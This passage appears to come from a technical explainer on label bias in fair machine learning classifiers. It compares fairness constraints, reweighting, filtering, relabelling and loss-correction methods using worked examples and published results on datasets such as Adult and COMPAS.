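A constraint can also harm group A. Suppose every label in the example population is correct, but the 200 people in B's top band have a true probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The right rule's true positive rate is then 81.5% in A and 68.4% in B. Equal opportunity closes the gap by rejecting about 118 people from A's 0.6 band, most of whom are qualified, and changes nothing for B. The classifier then makes about 24 fewer correct decisions.

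Blum and Stangl defend the assumption that groups are equally qualified by arguing that some crimes have similar true rates across groups. This defence helps only where such outside evidence exists, because an analyst cannot verify the assumption from the biased data alone.

Differences in qualification rates between groups cause less trouble when the features are informative. If the features determine exactly who is qualified, the correct decision rule makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equal opportunity whatever the qualification rate in each group. Liao and Naghizadeh's results also apply when the groups really differ, because the results concern whether a fairness constraint holds, not whether the decisions are correct. In their FICO data, 76% of white borrowers and 34% of Black borrowers counted as qualified.

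An organisation that is still unsure whether its labels are biased can compare how many correct decisions the constraint would gain or lose in each case. In the example with ρ_B at 0.2, equal opportunity gains 40 correct decisions if the labels are biased. If the same labels are accurate, members of B's 0.6 band have a 48% chance of being qualified, and the constraint loses eight correct decisions. On accuracy alone, the constraint is worth using if the chance that the labels are biased in this way is above one in six.

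At 0.4, the constraint again gains 40 correct decisions if the labels are biased, but it loses 72 if they are accurate, so it helps on average only if the chance of bias is above 64%. When the recorded difference between groups is large, people therefore need better evidence about how the labels arose before they rely on a constraint to correct it.

### Which constraint fits which noise model

Equalized odds is riskiest when only one group has flipped labels. Under one-sided flipping at 20%, the right rule's measured false positive rate is 43.7% in B and 34.8% in A. The constrained classifier applies the right rule to B but must raise A's measured rate to match B's inflated one. B gains 40 correct decisions, but the classifier accepts 41 more unqualified people from A and no more qualified ones. When instead only A's unqualified members have wrong labels, B's true positive rate drops from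 81.5% to 74.7%, although all of B's labels are correct.

The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 2,000 in the example population. The flip rates and the class-symmetric error rate are 20%, and the keep rate is 60%. The classifier can tell the groups apart and is allowed to decide at random within a band. A figure of 1,480 means the classifier has found the right rule. The last column gives the limits within which the successful constraints work. These limits apply only to these five bands and to equally qualified groups.

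| Noise model | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Recovery holds while |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided flipping | 1,440 | 1,480 | 1,439 | 1,480 | rρ_B < 1/6 |
| Missing positives | 1,440 | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,468 | r(1 − β) < 1/3 |
| Symmetric label bias | 1,400 | 1,463 | 1,465 | 1,480 | ρ < 1, if the groups are equally large |
| Mirror case | 1,440 | 1,463 | 1,443 | 1,480 | (1 − r)ρ_A < 1/6 |
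| Class-symmetric noise | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,480 | e < 1/2 |

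## Correcting the labels, the weights or the loss

A fairness constraint leaves the biased labels in place and limits which classifiers training may choose. Other repairs give some examples more weight, discard or change suspicious labels, or rewrite the loss so that the label errors cancel out on average. They differ mainly in what the analyst must know. Reweighting, filtering and relabelling can work without the labels' error rates, but they rely on an assumption, often that the groups are equally qualified. Loss correction needs an estimate of those rates for each group. Some methods need true labels for a sample of people.

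### Weights that match the two groups

If only a share β of B's positives remains in the data, counting each one 1/β times restores the original balance. Blum and Stangl show that the weighted errors equal the true errors on average, so ordinary training finds the right rule if it has enough data. They also point out that β can be estimated using group A's records. In the example population with a keep rate of 60%, B has 324 positives and 460 negatives, a ratio of 0.704. A has 540 positives and 460 negatives, a ratio of 1.174. Dividing B's ratio by A's gives the keep rate of 0.6, but only because the groups are equally qualified.

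The same idea works for flipped labels. The analyst chooses a weight Z for B's positives so that B's ratio of positives to negatives matches A's. If π is the share of positives in A, flipping leaves B with a share of π(1 − ρ_B), so

π/(1 − π) = Zπ(1 − ρ_B)/(1 − π(1 − ρ_B)),

which gives

Z = (1 − π(1 − ρ_B))/((1 − ρ_B)(1 − π)).

If half of A is positive and ρ_B is 0.25, Z is 0.625/0.375, or 5/3. The weighted classifier accepts members of B when Zq_B(x) is larger than 1 − q_B(x), that is, when

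p(x) > 1/((1 − ρ_B)(1 + Z)).

With these numbers the cut-off is 1/(0.75 × 8/3), which is exactly one half. Without the weight it would be 0.667.

At other values of π, the cut-off becomes

(1 − π)/(1 + (1 − ρ_B)(1 − 2π)),

which is not quite one half. In the example population, with π at 0.54 and ρ_B at 0.2, it is 0.491, and no decision changes. The shift grows as π moves away from one half. If 80% of people were qualified, the same flip rate would give a cut-off of 0.385, almost as far from one half as the uncorrected 0.625. Blum and Stangl's proof tolerates this because everyone in their model has a true probability of either η or 1 − η, and the shifted cut-off always falls between the two.

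An analyst who knows the flip rate can restore the one-half cut-off exactly with a weight of (1 + ρ_B)/(1 − ρ_B), or 1.5 when ρ_B is 0.2. But the right weight depends on the employer's cut-off. The firm that requires a probability of two thirds would need a weight of 1.75. With 1.5, its effective cut-off is 0.714, so it still wrongly rejects B's 0.7 band. Missing positives don't cause this problem, because the weight 1/β restores the probabilities themselves.

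Reweighting can also have no effect, as in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, which combines flipped positives with missing negatives. Suppose B has 240 members, 60 of them qualified, and the features identify the qualified members exactly. Two thirds of the 180 negatives are missing from the data, and labellers mark half of the positives as negative. The data now contain 30 positive labels and 90 negative ones, so 25% are positive, just as in the full population and in group A, and the weight is therefore 1. But the 60 qualified people have 30 positive labels and 30 negative ones, so a classifier that rejects the whole group does as well on the data as one that accepts them. With a slightly higher flip rate, rejecting everyone would do better. A weight of 5/3 would restore the one-half cut-off here too, but calculating it requires both the flip rate and the keep rates.

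### Weights learned from a fairness constraint

Jiang and Nachum find the weights by trial and error. The analyst names a fairness measure that the true labels are believed to satisfy, and the method adjusts the weights until the classifier satisfies it too. For demographic parity, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate.
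3. If a group's rate is too low, raise a coefficient λ for that group. If it is too high, lower it.
4. Give the group's positive examples a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ), so that a positive counts e^λ times as much as a negative.
5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Jiang and Nachum derived the form of the weights by assuming that a biased labeller stays as close to the truth as the bias allows. If closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant that depends on the group. They proved that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels of a slightly different mix of people.

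Missing positives have exactly this effect on B, with β as the constant. Flips don't have this effect, because even a person who is certain to be qualified has a chance ρ_B of a negative label. The mismatch may not matter much, since in the example with ρ_B at 0.2, any weight between about 1.1 and 2.1 on B's positives produces the right decisions. The choice of fairness measure matters more. When positives are missing, demographic parity is the wrong target and equal opportunity is a better one.

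Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five datasets with four fairness measures each. It had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons with ordinary training, adjusted cut-offs and a penalty method. But it could also raise the error rate, which went from 11.6% to 30.1% when the method enforced demographic parity on the crime data. These error rates are calculated against the recorded labels, so they don't measure whether the decisions became better or worse.

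Jiang and Nachum ran a more informative test, in which the correct labels were known. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share. Accuracy on correct test labels was 88.2% with ordinary training, 94.1% with the penalty method and 96.2% with learned weights, compared with 97.9% for a classifier trained on correct labels. An organisation with biased labels would have to guess the target share, which was known in this test.

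### Filtering out suspicious labels

To find labels that look wrong, confident learning sets a threshold for each label, the average probability that a model gives to that label among people who have it. If a person's probability for the opposite label is above that label's threshold, and it is the model's preferred answer, the method treats the recorded label as wrong and drops the example. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to take account of groups:

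1. Train one model on A's examples and an identical one on B's.
2. Use both models to score everyone in both groups.
3. Calculate a threshold for each model and label, but reduce the influence of very confident predictions. The function log(1 + x + x²/2) replaces each probability x before averaging, so 0.9 counts as 0.84 while 0.5 still counts as 0.49. Then subtract a small margin.
4. For each model, take the more probable label as its estimate of the true label if the probability reaches the threshold.
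5. Remove everyone whose recorded label conflicts with either model's estimate.
6. Train a third model on the people who remain.

The method repeats these steps for each small batch of training data. The lower thresholds are meant to protect correctly labelled people from disadvantaged groups, for whom models often make less confident predictions. On simulated data with symmetric bias at 40%, the change in step 3 cut the error rate from 3.6% to 0.9%. With one-sided flipping at the same rate, it cut the error rate only from 0.55% to 0.38%.

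Training a separate model for each group makes the most sense when only one group's labels have been flipped. If group B's labels are the flipped ones, a model trained only on group A's data can be used to find them, as long as the features relate to the true label in the same way in both groups. Under symmetric bias, both models are trained on wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared their filter with older methods on real datasets, repeating each test ten times. The table gives the test error and, in brackets, the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. The law-school data record who passed the bar exam, and the groups are defined by gender.

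| Dataset and bias | Plain confident learning | Jiang and Nachum's weights | Zhang and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, symmetric, 20% | 22.61% (17) | 18.89% (17) | 15.75% (12) |
| Adult, symmetric, 40% | 25.13% (24) | 20.10% (18) | 16.83% (15) |
| Adult, one-sided, 20% | 19.70% (14) | 16.36% (13) | 17.76% (7) |
| Adult, one-sided, 40% | 21.48% (16) | 17.53% (10) | 17.46% (9) |
| COMPAS, symmetric, 20% | 32.69% (20) | 34.21% (15) | 30.75% (15) |
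| COMPAS, symmetric, 40% | 49.75% (19) | 35.19% (16) | 31.86% (17) |
| COMPAS, one-sided, 20% | 33.00% (19) | 37.20% (11) | 30.75% (14) |
| COMPAS, one-sided, 40% | 32.08% (19) | 41.16% (4) | 30.06% (16) |
| Law school, symmetric, 20% | 15.49% (28) | 9.54% (5) | 9.09% (5) |
| Law school, symmetric, 40% | 16.01% (26) | 9.67% (6) | 9.31% (9) |
| Law school, one-sided, 20% | 18.12% (31) | 9.33% (1) | 8.99% (7) |
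| Law school, one-sided, 40% | 22.32% (31) | 9.39% (1) | 9.23% (8) |

On a fourth dataset, of credit records, the filter also had the lowest error in every test (18.8% to 19.3%), and no method had a gap above four points.

The filter had the lowest error in 15 of the 16 tests. The exception was Adult with one-sided flipping at 20%, where Jiang and Nachum's weights did better. The evidence on fairness is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their own figures for COMPAS and the law-school data contradict their claim that the filter consistently has the smallest gaps under one-sided flipping. On the law-school data with one-sided flipping at 20%, the filter's error is only a third of a point lower than that of the learned weights, but its gap is seven points, compared with one for the weights.

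A small gap can also accompany poor predictions. LongReMix, another older method, had the smallest gap on COMPAS under symmetric bias, at nine points, but its error was above 40%. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted the negative outcome for most people.

Filtering cannot separate wrong labels from correct ones when people share the same features and the same label, a limit that these tests do not isolate. In the example with ρ_B at 0.2, B's 0.6 band has 104 negative labels, of which only 24 are wrong. All 104 people have the same features, so the filter must keep or drop all of their labels. Filtering therefore suits data in which the features nearly determine who is qualified.

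### Changing the labels

Some methods flip suspicious labels instead of removing them. *GFLC*, from 2025, gives each example a score with three parts. The first measures how uncertain a classifier is about the person. The second measures how far the label disagrees with those of the ten most similar people, after an adjustment that strengthens links within close-knit clusters and weakens the others. The third measures how much flipping the label would bring the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. The method then flips the labels with the highest scores. It builds on Fair-OBNC, a 2024 method, mainly by adding the comparison with similar people.

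A rule borrowed from Fair-OBNC determines the number of flips. Each group's share of positive labels must end up within a set tolerance of the overall share. In the experiments, the tolerance was 5% of the overall share. The rule fits some noise models better than others. Under symmetric bias at 20%, the example groups have 63.2% and 43.2% positive labels, and the rule requires 74 flips in each direction. Since 92 labels are wrongly positive and 108 are wrongly negative, all the flips could be correct.

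Under one-sided flipping at 20%, the shares are 54% and 43.2%, and the rule flips 30 labels in each direction. But no positive label is wrong, so every flip from positive to negative adds an error. The flips from negative to positive can correct at most 30 of B's 108 wrong labels.

The researchers tested GFLC on a million simulated bank-account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They injected label errors at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% into one age group only, affecting positives and negatives equally. They report that GFLC achieved a better trade-off between performance and demographic parity than Fair-OBNC, especially at high error rates. They did not test symmetric label bias or one-sided flipping. They also shuffled the age column beforehand, which made the groups equal by design.

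Changing labels may also carry a legal risk. Jiang and Nachum cite the argument that a court could regard it as training on falsified data, and they offer reweighting as a way to avoid the risk.

### Undoing known flip rates in the loss

If the flip rates are known, the training penalty itself can be corrected. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* takes a correction by Natarajan and colleagues and applies it to each group separately. Let a be the chance that an unqualified member of the group has a positive label, and b the chance that a qualified member has a negative one. Let L₊ and L₋ be the penalties for the classifier's output if the true label is positive or negative. The corrected penalties are

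observed positive: ((1 − a)L₊ − bL₋)/(1 − a − b)

observed negative: ((1 − b)L₋ − aL₊)/(1 − a − b).

Averaged over the random label errors, these equal the penalty for the true label.

B's 0.6 band has 96 positive and 104 negative labels, with a = 0 and b = 0.2. If each mistake has a loss of 1 before correction, the corrected loss for a person with a positive label is 1/0.8 = 1.25 if rejected and −0.2/0.8 = −0.25 if accepted. The total loss is then 104 − 24 = 80 for accepting the whole band and 96 × 1.25 = 120 for rejecting it. These totals equal the numbers of true errors. The subtracted 24 accounts for the 24 qualified people with wrong labels, although nobody knows who they are. Unlike a single weight, the correction works at every cut-off.

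The method makes the result more sensitive to chance because it divides by 1 − a − b. When the rates a and b add up to almost one, a few labels can change the result substantially.

A moderately wrong estimate of the flip rate can still lead to the right decisions. If the analyst assumes a rate r for B when the real rate is ρ_B, the one-half rule's effective cut-off becomes (1 − r)/(2(1 − ρ_B)). In the example, with a real rate of 20%, any assumed rate between 4% and 36% gives the right decisions. But if B's labels are correct and the analyst assumes 30%, the cut-off drops to 0.35, and the classifier accepts 200 people, 120 of them unqualified.

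The researchers call this the surrogate loss. They also propose a group peer loss, which requires only the sum of a and b. It takes the ordinary penalty for a person and subtracts a multiple of the penalty for pairing the features of one random member of the same group with the label of another. The difference measures how much better the classifier fits the labels than it would by chance. Random label errors multiply this advantage by 1 − a − b, so the method divides by that number in each group. When half of a group is qualified, the best classifier under this loss is also the best under the true labels. Otherwise, the analyst must tune the multiple.

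Their correction of the fairness constraint is less reliable. It estimates the real true positive rate as (1 − b) times the measured one plus b times the measured false positive rate. This assumes that once the observed label is known, the prediction gives no further information about the true label, which is doubtful. Under one-sided flipping at 20%, the correct rule has a measured true positive rate of 81.5% in B, which matches its real rate. The formula lowers this to 73.9%, so a constraint that uses it would exclude the correct rule.

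The researchers tested both losses with equalized odds, injecting label errors at different rates in each group. On Adult, for example, they flipped 15% of women's positive labels and 55% of men's to negative, and 45% of women's negative labels and 35% of men's to positive. They estimated the error rates by applying confident learning to each group separately. The table shows the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. They injected no errors into the test labels.

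| Dataset | No correction | Surrogate loss, true rates | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, true rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4 (76.1%) | 1.5 (81.2%) | 1.4 (76.0%) | 1.2 (77.0%) | 1.7 (75.1%) |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 12.9 (53.7%) | 0.9 (65.7%) | 2.5 (58.8%) | 1.4 (60.3%) | 1.4 (57.6%) |
| COMPAS, violent crime, four groups | 7.2 (52.2%) | 4.8 (53.1%) | 7.8 (55.4%) | 2.1 (55.6%) | 0.7 (52.7%) |
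| German credit records | 2.7 (70.5%) | 11.8 (68.5%) | 11.1 (71.5%) | 0.0 (70.0%) | 1.6 (70.5%) |

Both losses usually narrowed the gap, even with estimated noise rates. On Adult, however, the surrogate loss improved accuracy only with the true rates. On the German records, it made the gap much wider, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's small size (1,000 people). The peer loss had a gap of exactly zero there, but that result needs checking, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction would also have no gap.

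In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the group peer loss always had a higher error than their filter, but under one-sided flipping it had smaller gaps on COMPAS and the law-school data.

Ignoring the flip rates can also do harm. In another test on Adult, the researchers flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and required equal true positive rates. Accuracy for men, whose labels they had not touched, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%.

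Correcting accurate labels is just as risky. When the researchers applied their methods to Adult without injecting errors, the gap grew from 0.5 points to 3.5 with the surrogate loss and 3.8 with the peer loss. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and 81.2%, respectively. On COMPAS the gap shrank, which they take as a possible sign that its original labels are more biased. They warn that careless correction of accurate labels can increase inequality, and they advise against using the methods just to make a model look fairer.

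### True labels for some people

A sample of true labels can reveal errors that depend on features, as well as the flip rates. *GFLC* describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens for health data, in which a clinical expert reviews a small subset of patient records. The method learns the pattern of errors from this subset and then trains on all the data, weighting each example. It needs no noise model in advance.

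Where to look for better labels depends on how the bias arose. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, distinguish three sources. The label may record the wrong thing, as when a hospital uses the cost of care as a measure of illness. A measuring device may be less accurate for one group. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Finally, the people who assign the labels may be prejudiced. Careful instructions can help with prejudiced labellers, but not when the label records the wrong thing.

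### Why more of the same labels can make matters worse

A larger dataset reduces random error, but it also makes the classifier reproduce the label bias more reliably. Suppose a simple classifier follows the majority label among people like those in B's 0.6 band, where 48% of labels are positive. With 25 labels, the majority is positive by chance 42% of the time, and the classifier then correctly accepts the band. With 2,501 labels, this happens only about 2% of the time.

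Li and colleagues found the same pattern with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses whose labels would be most useful to collect next. They treated the income labels in Adult as biased measures of what people deserved to earn. To simulate the true labels, they changed women's negative labels to positive until women had the same share of positives as men. About a third of men but only a tenth of women have a positive recorded label, so this amounts to one-sided flipping in which roughly 70% of women's true positives are recorded as negative.

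They started with ten labelled people and added one at a time, up to a budget of 200, using a method designed to narrow the gap in true positive rates. The classifier was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, and the difference shrank as the data grew. It was less accurate for women when judged by the simulated true labels, and both this difference and the real gap in true positive rates widened. An algorithm that uses the recorded labels to identify the disadvantaged group would therefore have selected men as the group to help.

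A second experiment used real labelling errors. Li and colleagues took 1,471 tweets, each checked for offensive language by about ten paid annotators. To create a worst case, they kept only one label per tweet, from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. As the algorithm collected more of these labels, the measured gap in accuracy approached zero while the real gap grew. The other active-learning strategies they tried, including random selection, gave similar results.

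Additional biased data with the same known flip rates can still be useful after the loss is corrected, because a corrected loss requires more examples than an ordinary one to reach the same precision.

### Choosing a repair

An analyst who has settled on a noise model can choose a repair in this order:

1. If better labels are obtainable, pay for a random sample from both groups before buying more of the old ones. Use part of it to estimate the error rates and keep the rest for testing.
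2. If positives are missing and the keep rate is known, weight the remaining ones by 1/β.
3. If labels are flipped and the rates are known approximately, correct the loss for each group. Repeat the training with the lowest and highest plausible rates.
4. If the rates are unknown but outside evidence suggests that the groups are equally qualified, use matching weights, learned weights or a fairness constraint.
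5. If the features almost determine who is qualified, try a filter.
6. If none of these conditions holds, leave the labels alone. A correction would then be a guess about which group the labels favour.

Each repair can fail in a recognisable way. Most of the signs below require at least a few true labels.

| Repair | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Matching weights | The weight is close to 1 although checks have found many wrong labels in B |
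| Learned weights | The weights keep growing but the gap does not close, or accuracy falls on the checked sample |
| Filtering | Reviewers find that most of the removed labels were correct |
| Changing labels | Reviewers reject most of the flips, or the method removes positives from groups that had no undeserved ones |
| Loss correction | Decisions change sharply within the plausible range of rates, or the average corrected penalty falls well below zero, which a true penalty cannot do |
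| Collecting more of the same labels | The gap shrinks on the recorded labels but grows on the checked sample |
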